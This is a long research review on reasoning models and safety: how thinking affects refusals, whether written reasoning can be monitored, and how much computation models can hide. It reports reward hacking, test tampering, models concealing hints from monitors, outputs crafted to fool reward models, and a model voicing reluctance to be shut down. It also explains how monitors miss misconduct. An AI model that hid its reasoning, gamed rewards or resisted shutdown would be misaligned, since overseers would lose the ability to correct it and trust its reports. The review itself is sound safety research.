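In the tests by Ri and colleagues, thinking usually made no difference. The usual outcome was the same with thinking on or off for 70% to 97% of prompts, and no model improved on harmful and harmless requests together. A simple classifier could often use a model's activations at the first token of its reasoning to predict whether it would refuse. Given one prompt that the model refused and one that it answered, the classifier correctly identified which was which 84% to 95% of the time. Once a model had written the first fifth of its reasoning, different continuations seldom changed the outcome. Between 71% and 92% of the passages where the reasoning seemed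 to switch between refusing and answering had no measurable effect on the outcome.

This is in some tension with self-jailbreaking, in which a single sentence changes how the model sees a request. But Ri's team did find a minority of passages that changed the outcome, nearly always in the direction the text suggested, and the two studies mostly used different models. Chan and colleagues' results fall in between. Their classifier could make useful predictions many sentences ahead, but it needed to see about half of the reasoning before its predictions were reliable.

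### Low effort and high effort

Many current models offer several levels of reasoning effort, so comparisons need not be limited to reasoning on or off. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) studies harmful requests split into fragments and scattered through a long text. The share of safe responses was 27.0% at low effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. At low effort, the model usually put the fragments together but failed to recognise that the result was harmful. Without the long surrounding text, the shares were 72%, 91% and 92%, so extra reasoning helped more when the harm was harder to see. Going from medium to high effort more than doubled the length of the reasoning but improved safety less than going from low to medium.

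More reasoning effort doesn't always help. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (October 2026), models faced 285 choices that tested whether they would put protecting a particular subject ahead of an action's physical consequences. Several models did this less often at higher effort, but one did it more often at its highest setting than at the next-highest, and another hardly changed. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) reports that deeper reasoning improved accuracy on ordinary logic and mathematics problems but made models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, easier to mislead with altered ones. The models became less robust, but this doesn't show that their aims became worse.

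Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. In one task, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, then some irrelevant mathematics, and must say how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. The researchers saw no such decline on standard arithmetic tests.

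They also gave models 15 sets of questions about behaviour relevant to safety. A typical question in one set asks whether the model minds that its developers have decided to unplug it. As reasoning grew longer, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. For o3 the share rose from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek-R1 it stayed at about 71% to 72%. Trends on most of the other sets were flat or erratic.

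Longer reasoning did cause the decline for Claude Sonnet 4, but this is only one model, and it was answering multiple-choice questions, not trying to avoid being shut down. With more time, the model often wrote about a reluctance to stop existing, then questioned whether the feeling was genuine. With a small reasoning budget, it also acknowledged a preference for continuing to exist, but discussed it in practical terms. It tended to deny such a preference outright only when it did no reasoning. We can't tell from this which answers better predict what the model would do.

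### Wrong aims or incoherence

A model that thinks for longer and then fails might be pursuing the wrong goal or might simply have lost its way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to separate these by running models at least 30 times on the same question and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose an agent should transfer £100. If it always transfers £110, its average squared error is 100, all of it bias. If it transfers £90 half the time and £110 the other half, its average squared error is still 100, but all of it is variance. The researchers call the share of the error due to variance incoherence. It is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

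They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on science questions, coding and questions about AI risk, adapting the formula to each task. The models' errors were more incoherent on questions they reasoned about for longer. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was about as accurate as the shorter half, but its errors were considerably more incoherent.

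When the researchers instead told the models to think for longer, accuracy rose and incoherence fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. So length itself probably doesn't cause the incoherence. Confusion probably makes a model write more, whereas being told to think for longer gives it a chance to notice and correct mistakes. Averaging several attempts also reduced the variance, but an agent that has already acted in the world often can't try again.

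Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure has a weakness here, at least in its squared-error form. If an agent cheats on a task with probability p, and we score cheating as 1 and honest work as 0, then

bias² = p², variance = p(1 − p), incoherence = p(1 − p)/p = 1 − p

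An agent that cheats in one run out of ten is therefore 90% incoherent on that task, even if its cheating is deliberate and skilful. o3 would count as perfectly coherent on the research task where METR saw it hack the reward in every run. High incoherence means that failures are irregular, but they may still be deliberate.

The researchers also believe the rewards in their tasks had no meaningful flaws. When a reward does encourage the wrong thing, they worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model would pursue the flawed objective more consistently. Their results therefore offer little reassurance about judges that make systematic mistakes.

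### Training decides which way thinking pushes

Both bracketed terms in the equation for harmful answers can be positive. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* reports that training models to imitate another model's reasoning made them less safe whether thinking was on or off, so some of the loss in safety exists before the model writes any reasoning. Yong and Bach cite 2025 work by Jiang and colleagues, who found that stopping reasoning models from thinking made them substantially safer, so thinking added to the harm in those models.

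A further experiment suggests this isn't a fixed property of thinking. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026), two small models began to write long reasoning in about half of their responses after training on reasoning examples. Those responses were harmful far more often than the rest, although 67% of the harmful ones mentioned safety or ethics in the reasoning. The researchers then repeated the training with a penalty meant to preserve the model's safety.

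| Model | Training | Responses with long reasoning | Harmful share of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Reasoning only | 46% | 42% |
| 3 billion parameters | With penalty | 100% | 10% |
| 7 billion parameters | Reasoning only | 60% | 39% |
| 7 billion parameters | With penalty | 18% | 42% |

Multiplying the columns gives the share of all responses that were harmful and used long reasoning. This share fell from about 19% to 10% in the smaller model and from about 23% to 8% in the larger one. The larger model became safer mostly by thinking less often. The smaller one became much safer even though it thought every time, so a change in training had made long reasoning less dangerous.

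Open reasoning models thus lose many of their refusals mainly because of their training, which affects the answer partly through the reasoning. The length of the reasoning also has an effect, but it is usually smaller and varies between models. It is clearest where a model needs time to recognise a concealed harm. OpenAI's gpt-oss models benefit most consistently from thinking, as we might expect since OpenAI developed deliberative alignment. Part of that benefit, though, is that they become more willing to refuse any request, harmful or not.

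Nearly all of this evidence concerns refusals and stated preferences. For agents, the closest comparison is OpenAI's hacking test with the planted targets, where GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both ran at maximum reasoning effort, so the difference must lie in the models. Mowshowitz argues that deliberation helps a model apply rules it is already disposed to follow, but would only make a model with bad aims better at doing the wrong thing.

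## Does the written reasoning show what produced the answer?

A model may write in its reasoning that it has noticed a defect, or make an excuse for helping with a harmful request, and then give an answer that doesn't reveal this. An obvious back-up is to read the reasoning too, or have another model read it, but this helps only if the reasoning contains what the reader needs to know.

### Faithful reasoning and monitorable reasoning

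A model's written reasoning can be unfaithful, meaning it misdescribes how the model reached its answer, and still be monitorable, meaning a reader can tell what the model did. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) describes a hypothetical model that receives a maths problem too hard for it to solve, with a clue that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2. The model writes that it dreamt it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The model made up the dream, but a reader can easily see that it didn't solve the problem.

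Monitorability also depends on the reader. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI give the example of a monitor that can't understand faithful reasoning because it is written in French.

Nobody can yet read a network's whole computation and compare it with its written reasoning, so researchers use indirect tests. They plant a hint in the request and check whether the model mentions it, edit the reasoning and check whether the answer changes, or ask a second model to predict something from the reasoning.

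### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues published an influential early test in 2023, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, they built sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. The feature changed the models' answers, but the models' reasoning gave other reasons for those answers.

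Suppose a model answers B to a question, but answers C when a hint favouring C is added and nothing else changes. The hint probably caused the switch. If the written reasoning gives a case for C without mentioning the hint, it omits a likely cause of the answer.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied this test to reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and counted how often a model's reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reinforcement learning on outcomes raised the rate modestly, then stopped helping. Models that learned in training to exploit hints as a reward hack mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

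Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and the model switched to that answer in 10,276 runs. The table shows how often the reasoning in those runs acknowledged the hint, for the five kinds of hint that consisted of added text.

| Content of the hint | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
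| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's data tags list this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% |

The models disclosed hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that put social pressure on them. This pattern is more useful for detecting cheating than the reverse would be, but it makes the reasoning a poor guide to flattery. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size was a poor predictor of its rate.

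These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the rate Chen's team had found. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the first study, and that his judge accepted looser acknowledgements. For Qwen3.5-27B, the rate was 68.3% with one judge and 98.9% with a keyword search backed by a panel of three other models. So the figures are more useful for comparing models and hints within a study than for measuring how much the written reasoning leaves out.

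The reasoning was still far more informative than the answer. By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their answers only 28.6% of the time. For gpt-oss-120b the figures were 93% and 0%. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement in their answers, but they may just be giving short answers to multiple-choice questions. Either way, a judge who read only the answers would usually not have learned that a hint was involved.

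*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to calling reasoning unfaithful whenever it doesn't mention a hint. Doing so assumes that a network's internal computation could be written out cleanly as a step-by-step story. Similarly, a person may give two true reasons for picking a restaurant and leave out the smell of bread from the door. The omission matters if someone needed to know about the bread, which is a question of monitorability.

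### Edited reasoning

A model might also settle on an answer straight away and write the reasoning only to justify it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested for this by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changed. They used a chat model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and collected 100 samples of reasoning per question. Most samples were only three to six sentences long.

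Researchers cut a model's reasoning short and asked it to answer at once. On algebra word problems, the full reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of elementary science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time, so the model had usually settled on its answer before writing any reasoning.

The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's written reasoning. In one problem, 30% of an imaginary people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model had correctly worked out that 7.2% of the people own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. Its answer evidently depended on the written reasoning.

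The researchers made two further edits to check whether the model was doing computation that the text didn't show. They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which gave the model extra forward passes but no words, and its accuracy didn't improve. They also had another model reword the reasoning. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the wording probably didn't carry a hidden code.

Larger models relied on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight sets of questions, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. Models also relied less on reasoning for easier addition problems, probably because a model has little need for reasoning when it can already answer the question without it. If so, the written reasoning for any given task will show less about what produced the answer as models improve, though better models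 are also given harder tasks.

These edits show whether the answer depends on the text, but the text may leave out other influences on the answer. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent view of the model's internal reasoning to check the text against.

### When a task requires written reasoning

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why a model might reveal its thinking. It may tend to reason in writing even when it doesn't need to, a tendency that further training could remove. Or the task may be too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning.

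The claim about hard tasks rests on the same limit as Roger's argument that a model can do little plotting in a single forward pass. Because of how a Transformer works, it can do only so many dependent steps in one pass, so a longer series must pass through the text. Korbak and his co-authors add that people can by default understand this text, because models learn to write from human language. Unlike the limit on steps, this is an observation about current models and could stop being true.

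METR tested this by giving a model clues to the answers of maths problems it had failed in ten attempts out of ten. If the model then got a problem right, it must have used the clue. The answers were whole numbers instead of multiple-choice options, so the model was unlikely to guess them.

The 131 clues ranged from very simple to complex. One complex clue was an email exchange about a brainteaser, which the reader had to solve before adding 4 to the answer. The researchers counted a clue as requiring written reasoning if the model gave the right interpretation a probability of 1% or less when it couldn't reason in writing.

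The tests covered 21,272 runs with such clues, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B. A model plausibly hid its use of the clue in only three runs, where it neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps of working it out. By a stricter standard, which required the model to admit using the clue, the reasoning was often unfaithful even when the clue was complex.

METR then used OpenAI's o3 to classify whether the model had really solved the problem, showing it the reasoning and answer but not the clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It did almost as well with clues so simple that the model didn't need written reasoning to use them. This is probably because an answer to a very hard problem looks odd without a derivation. Other kinds of misconduct may not leave anything so obviously missing.

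The researchers needed an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, and that prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more often. To check this, METR had people try to make the models hide their reasoning, including expert prompters who spent 119 hours on it. The results held up against modest efforts to do so.

Newer models show a similar difference between simple and complex hints. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* reports that every model it tested followed simple hints without disclosing them. The rate at which they did so was 3 percentage points above the no-hint baseline for gpt-oss-120b and 38 points above for GPT-5.5. Models followed complex hints hardly more often than they would have chosen the same answer without a hint.

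Korbak and his colleagues warn that this protection is limited. Even on a hard task, a model might write out the innocent part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part in its activations. Some dangerous acts also need little reasoning. Planning a secret escape over several weeks probably takes a lot of working memory, but an agent that controls a bank's payments can do serious damage with one transfer. And as models learn to do more reasoning in their activations, fewer tasks will require them to write it out.

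### Measuring monitorability

If what matters is whether a reader can spot misconduct, researchers can measure that directly. Guan's team at OpenAI scores a monitor by two rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of runs with the behaviour in question that the monitor flags. The true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of runs without the behaviour that it leaves alone. The score, called g-mean², is their product:

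g-mean² = TPR × TNR

A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest runs scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Flagging half of all runs at random scores 0.25, and flagging everything or nothing scores 0.

Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here. If a model cheats in 1% of runs, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. Accuracy would also make a model that cheats less appear easier to monitor. G-mean² allows fairer comparisons between models because it doesn't depend on how common the cheating is.

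But that also makes it a poor guide to how much work a monitor's false alarms would create. Suppose an agent cheats in 1,000 of a million runs. The monitor that scores 0.72 catches 800 of them, but also flags 99,900 honest runs, so more than 99% of its alarms are false. Guan and colleagues expect fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic than in their tests, and say false alarms haven't been a big obstacle when they monitor Codex use inside OpenAI.

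The researchers use three kinds of test. In an intervention test, they change something in the request and see whether the model's behaviour changes, as with planted hints. For example, a model reads a real anecdote and says whether the person who wrote it was in the wrong. In one version, the user claims to have written it. If this claim makes the verdicts kinder, the monitor should find signs of its influence in the reasoning.

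Intervention tests have a statistical complication. Suppose that a model picks answer C 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with a hint pointing to C. Some of its C answers would have occurred anyway, and nobody can tell which. The smallest share that the hint must have caused is

(0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 ≈ 0.71

The monitor therefore gets a perfect sensitivity score if it flags at least 71% of the C answers that followed a hint. That threshold is lenient, because the hint may have caused a larger share of those answers. For example, if the model followed the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guessed among the four options, the hint caused 94% of its C answers.

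When a hint hardly affects the model, the calculation is mostly noise. This noise probably distorted one of the results for OpenAI's o3. The code released with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026) includes a new filter for such cases.

A process test uses problems that can be solved in only a few known ways. In one, a muon (a short-lived particle) travels 1,000 metres during an average lifetime of two millionths of a second. Dividing distance by time gives a speed greater than that of light, so a model that gets the right answer must have used relativity. Experts listed three ways to solve the problem, and the monitor looks for one of them in the reasoning. A model that gets the answer wrong may still have tried a valid method and made an arithmetic error, so the test counts only the true-positive rate, which is how often the monitor finds a valid method when the answer is right.

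In an outcome-property test, the result shows what the model did. Some of the coding tasks set requirements that no program should be able to meet, so if the tests pass, the model must have tampered with them. The monitor then looks for the decision to cheat. This kind of test is the closest to real monitoring, but the researchers have to be right that the task is impossible. If a model finds an honest solution they didn't expect, it will count as cheating.

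### Longer reasoning, better monitoring

With GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor, Guan's team found most reasoning models fairly but not perfectly monitorable. A monitor that read only the reasoning did much better than one that saw only the actions and final answers, which is strong evidence that judging outputs misses a lot, even when every action is included. Showing the monitor everything usually worked best. But in a few of OpenAI's own training runs, the agent's final response contained text that fooled the monitor and looked meant to fool a reward model.

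Monitors also did better when the models reasoned for longer, and generally did poorly at low reasoning effort. A developer can therefore replace a model running at low effort with a smaller one running at high effort, and get similar ability with reasoning that is easier to monitor. The smaller model uses more computing power overall, which the researchers call a monitorability tax. Asking the model follow-up questions and reading its reasoning about them also helped.

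Chen's team found that reasoning tended to be longer when it concealed a hint than when it disclosed one. This seems to contradict OpenAI's result, but the two studies compared different things. OpenAI raised the effort setting, which gives a model more room to write down what it is doing. Chen's team compared runs that disclosed a hint with runs that didn't, and a model may need more words to argue for a wrong answer without giving its real reason. Young compared 12 models with one another and found no consistent relationship between length and disclosure.

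Among the outcome-property tests, monitors most clearly missed misconduct in tasks with broken or missing tools. In these tasks, the model could misbehave by saying that it had finished the job. That takes hardly any reasoning, so the written reasoning often didn't show it, as we would expect from Korbak's argument.

All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may be better at interpreting the reasoning of other OpenAI models. This could have inflated the scores of OpenAI's models relative to those of the three models from other companies.

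### Does a reward on the answer keep the reasoning readable?

If the reward covers only the answer, a model gains nothing directly by making its reasoning misleading. Guan's team tested whether the reasoning stayed readable in two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, for early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. On average, monitorability rose at the start of both runs and then mostly held steady, with a considerable dip in the middle of the GPT-5.1 Codex Max run. These changes mostly followed changes in the length of the reasoning. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning did no meaningful damage, but stressed that they had only two runs. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which tracked g-mean² during the training of two other models, is also optimistic. GPT-6 Astra has since proved less monitorable than earlier models in OpenAI's standard tests, according to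 the system card passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

Yan and Hewitt asked what happens when the reward is wrong. For each of three tasks, they wrote a true reward, which matched the instructions, and a misspecified reward, which was given for something else.

In the length task, the model had to answer a request within a word limit, but the misspecified reward was given only for going over it. In the judging task, the model compared a response from Google's Gemini with one from Claude that people had liked equally well. The true reward was highest for an even split, and the misspecified reward was highest for giving Gemini 90%. In the coding task, the true reward required the program to pass all ten tests, while the misspecified reward required it to pass at least one and fail at least one.

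For every task, they trained two copies each of gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, one with each reward, and repeated the training three times. Both copies received identical requests, so a monitor couldn't succeed just by noticing a suspicious hint in the prompt. They gave the monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, the request and the reasoning but not the output, and asked it whether the model was pursuing the stated aim.

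Models trained on the misspecified reward hacked in 87% of runs on average, compared with 5% for those trained on the true reward. The monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks. The table gives averages over the three models, and its last column shows the effect of a remedy that Yan and Hewitt call reward description training.

| Task | Hacks, true reward | Hacks, misspecified reward | g-mean² | g-mean² with the remedy |
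|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0% | 100% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Judging | 0% | 98% | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Coding | 14% | 62% | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| All | 5% | 87% | 0.13 | 0.37 |

In the length task, the models mainly reasoned about staying within the limit, then wrote up to three times as many words as allowed. In the judging task, they hardly ever mentioned which company's model had written a response. In the coding task, the monitor did well when the reasoning included a draft of the program, because the monitor could find the bug in the draft. But in some training runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which contained nothing the monitor could use.

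The update rule may explain why a reward on the answer could produce this. The reward did not favour attempts in which the model announced the hack. Yan and Hewitt set the word limit so that about nine in ten of the original model's practice responses would fit. When a response ran over by accident, the reasoning before it presumably contained no plan to break the limit, and training would have reinforced both the reasoning and the response.

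On the length task, the original models, which had never learned to hack, broke the limit 85% to 93% of the time when they wrote answers from the trained models' reasoning. So the reasoning helped produce the hack, perhaps by listing too many topics to cover in a short answer. Because the answer depends on it, reasoning like this could pass an editing test like Lanham's without showing a reader that the model is hacking.

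Yan and Hewitt tested whether the open contradiction between the instructions and the reward was to blame by removing the word limit from the request and retraining the models on the length task. The average g-mean² hardly changed, going from 0.21 to 0.19. A stronger monitor helped somewhat on the length and coding tasks but not on judging, where the reasoning didn't contain the relevant information.

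### Describing the reward

Yan and Hewitt's remedy begins with an ordinary training run. Every ten steps, they saved the model's attempts at 50 held-out requests, along with the rewards. A language model then read attempts from the five requests whose rewards varied most and wrote eight guesses about what the reward favoured. The researchers put each guess in the original model's prompt and kept the one that raised its reward the most. One guess was that the reward favoured the response written by Gemini, whatever its quality.

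They then restarted training from the original model. For each request, they included the description in the prompt for half of the attempts. The algorithm updated the model as if the description hadn't been there, so the model learned to mention the reward without it. The model began to write things like "We need to produce buggy solution", and the monitor now flagged 85% of the hacks.

The table understates the improvement on coding. If a model set out to write a faulty program and failed every test, the run didn't count as a hack, so the monitor lost marks for correctly spotting the attempt. A second score measures only whether the monitor can tell which reward a model was trained on. It rose from 0.17 to 0.82 on coding and from 0.17 to 0.59 over all three tasks.

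The remedy also caused some false alarms. On the judging task, models trained on the true reward learned to write that they should aim for an even split regardless of quality, and the monitor sometimes flagged this as suspicious.

Reward description training makes hacking visible but doesn't stop it, as the models still hacked in 79% of runs. The description may be its most useful product, because a developer who reads that the reward favours incorrect programs can fix the reward before training again. The method worked on simple flaws that affected nearly every attempt. Occasional flaws would probably be harder to infer.

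The experiment's design also contributed to the monitor's failure. Anyone who saw the output of the length task could count the words. The judging task is more worrying, because a strong preference for one response looks like an ordinary opinion, and the bias appears only over many comparisons.

### Why the studies disagree

Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) offer a way to predict when training makes reasoning less monitorable. They split the reward into a part that depends on the output and a part that depends on the text of the reasoning:

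R = R_output(o) + R_reasoning(c)

To earn a high output reward, the model has to do whatever computation leads to a good output. The reasoning reward affects only what the model writes along the way. This is a problem if a truthful description of the computation wouldn't earn a high reasoning reward.

Suppose a model can pass its coding tests only by cheating, and a monitor deducts points whenever its reasoning mentions cheating. The reward for passing the tests then conflicts with the reward for the reasoning, because the model scores best if it cheats without writing about it. If the monitor instead rewards writing in capital letters, the model can still write about its cheating, so the two rewards are independent, or "orthogonal". If it rewards valid steps in a proof, both rewards favour the same thing, and Kaufmann's team call them aligned.

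The researchers tested these predictions on two tasks, inserting a hidden flaw into code and tracking coin flips. Monitorability fell when the rewards conflicted and stayed high otherwise. In the coin task, a length penalty was enough to create a conflict, because the model switched to abbreviations that a reader couldn't interpret with confidence. Conflicting rewards were also harder to learn, which may explain why some earlier attempts to induce hidden reasoning failed.

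This explains much of the disagreement. OpenAI says it puts no direct pressure on the style or content of the reasoning during reinforcement learning, so the two runs that Guan's team followed had little conflict of this kind. Experiments that penalise a model for writing about misconduct create that conflict on purpose.

That explanation doesn't account for Yan and Hewitt's results, since they gave no reward for the reasoning. Kaufmann's team assume that the reasoning starts out transparent, and they are mainly concerned with computation that has to happen in the text. A model can write too much, favour a response with a particular label, or copy an answer from a simple hint without working anything out in writing. For hints, this is consistent with the disclosure rate of under 2% that Chen's team found after training.

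A reward on the answer can also affect the reasoning indirectly, because the same parameters produce both. Korbak and his co-authors warn that a model trained to make its answers look good may start to make its reasoning look good too. Guan's team cite evidence that this sometimes happens.

Reading the reasoning therefore works best against misconduct that takes planning, such as getting around an impossible test. It is much weaker against habits that a model can follow without working anything out. A judge with a consistent bias can easily train such habits into a model.

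## How much can a model work out without writing it down?

Someone who reads a model's reasoning can catch a plot only if the model has to write it down. Before reasoning models existed, Carlsmith and Roger argued that a model would have to, because a single forward pass has too little room for an elaborate plot. Their argument no longer helps a judge who sees only final answers, since a reasoning model can plot in text that the judge never reads. It still helps someone who reads that text, as long as models can't do much in their activations alone, but GPT-6 Astra can do far more there than earlier models.

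### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Each layer of a Transformer works on the results of the layer below it. When the model processes a new token, each layer can also use activations from earlier tokens, but only those computed in lower layers. Within the network, information can therefore move up through the layers or on to later tokens, but never back down. A result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only if the model writes a token, which then enters at the bottom on the next pass.

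Suppose a network has 60 layers and needs 20 of them to do one division. It can do three divisions in a single pass, enough to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 without writing anything first. If a pair of larger numbers takes ten divisions, the network needs at least four passes and must write down three intermediate results.

Engineers disagree about what counts as a layer, which makes layers an awkward unit. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a measure that doesn't depend on layers. Opaque serial depth, as they call it, is the length of the longest chain of calculations, each depending on the one before, that a model can do between two points that people can read. For an ordinary language model, those points are the tokens.

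To calculate it, they redraw the network as a circuit of very simple operations. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or applies a simple function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output, and the depth of a network f is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that gives the same results:

depth(f) = min over circuits C ( max over paths P in C ( length of P ) )

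Operations that run in parallel count as one step. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two sums. A tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output has a depth of at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The limit on size rules out a giant table of answers to every possible input, which could be shallow no matter how much reasoning it replaced.

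Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is probably intractable, so the researchers calculate upper bounds. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, the bound is

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum of about 131,000 tokens this comes to 11,662. Going from 1,000 tokens to the maximum adds only about 140 steps, so a longer text gives the model more to work on in parallel but hardly lengthens the chain. These steps are single additions and multiplications, so 11,662 of them amount to far fewer steps of thought.

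Complexity theory gives some support to the idea that plotting needs a long chain of reasoning. Under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits of reasonable size can't solve some problems that a computer can solve efficiently one step after another. One such problem is planning a series of actions whose outcomes are partly random. But these results describe how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, so they don't rule out a network finding a short plan, or a good enough one, in a single pass.

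### Designs that reason without text

Other designs let a model keep reasoning without writing anything readable. In the table, L is the number of layers, D the number of activations per token in each layer, and K the number of unwritten reasoning steps.

| Design | What carries the reasoning forward | Opaque serial depth grows in line with |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | Written tokens | L × (log T + log D) |
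| Recurrent network | A state passed from each token to the next | (L + T) × log D |
| Latent chain of thought | Activations fed back in place of words | L × K × (log T + log D) |
| Memory that stores activations | Whatever the model saved earlier | No limit set by L, T and D |

A network as deep as Gemma 3 27B that took 1,000 latent steps could perform nearly 12 million operations in sequence before producing a word. For this figure, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that nobody can read the latent steps. They acknowledge that "readable" has no precise definition, and what counts as readable greatly affects the result.

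Recurrent depth is a milder change, in which a looped model runs the same layers several times for each token. Looping 48 layers four times gives the depth of 192 layers without adding parameters, and the model writes no text between loops.

However, limiting the number of loops per token may not limit the depth of the computation. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a design that saves memory by reusing storage slots. Suppose the model loops up to ten times per token but has only five slots. The sixth loop then overwrites what the first stored. When the next token's first loop reads that slot, it gets the result of the previous token's sixth loop and can continue from there. The chain of computation grows by about five loops with every token, and none of its contents have to appear in the text.

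Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a version of the measure that companies could report. It treats a token as readable if the model first learned its meaning by predicting text or other human-readable material, even if later reinforcement learning makes the reasoning hard to follow. For a standard Transformer the depth is then roughly

L × ( 4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17 )

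where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 80 layers, 8,192 activations per layer and 131,072 tokens, this gives 80 × 86 = 6,880, and looping the whole stack twice would double it. By this measure no open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000, and Redwood would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. Looping 60 layers twice in place of 120 separate layers changes nothing, but doubling the depth is equivalent to years of growth at the usual rate.

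A developer can calculate this number before training begins, when it is still easy to choose another design. But it is only an indirect measure of how much a model can work out without writing it down. It doesn't reflect how well the model has learned to use its layers, and Redwood admits that the number overstates the concern about one DeepSeek model, which does many small calculations in sequence.

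### Timing unwritten reasoning

Researchers test models on increasingly difficult tasks while preventing them from writing any reasoning. A model's no-CoT (no chain-of-thought) time horizon is how long people typically need for a task that the model gets right half the time under this restriction.

Greenblatt made an early estimate in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*. He found that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes on competition mathematics, and that the horizon doubled every nine months across successive models. He had no human timings, so he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate how long a typical contestant would take.

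Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describe a much broader study, *Think Fast*, which they and 18 co-authors published in June 2026. It covered 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5, and 43 benchmarks including mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and the use of tools. Some of the human times came from existing data or small trials, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve relating the chance of success to the human time t:

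p(t) = σ( a × ln(h/t) )

As before, σ turns a number into a probability. The parameter a sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero, so the chance of success is 50%.

Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about 3 minutes. That horizon had doubled every 373 days (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days). As a check, the researchers measured each problem's difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve it. By that measure, GPT-5.5 could solve problems that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens without writing out its own reasoning, and the token figure had doubled every 437 days. The time horizon for software tasks with written reasoning had been doubling about twice as fast, mostly because recent models gained more from writing their reasoning than from doing more in each pass.

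Ward and colleagues call their estimates a lower bound, because forcing a reasoning model to answer at once is unnatural and better prompts might get more out of it. But some of their benchmarks test factual recall, and a model that remembers an answer hasn't done several minutes of reasoning. They also measured only what models could do without written reasoning, and some models write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

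### The jump with GPT-6 Astra

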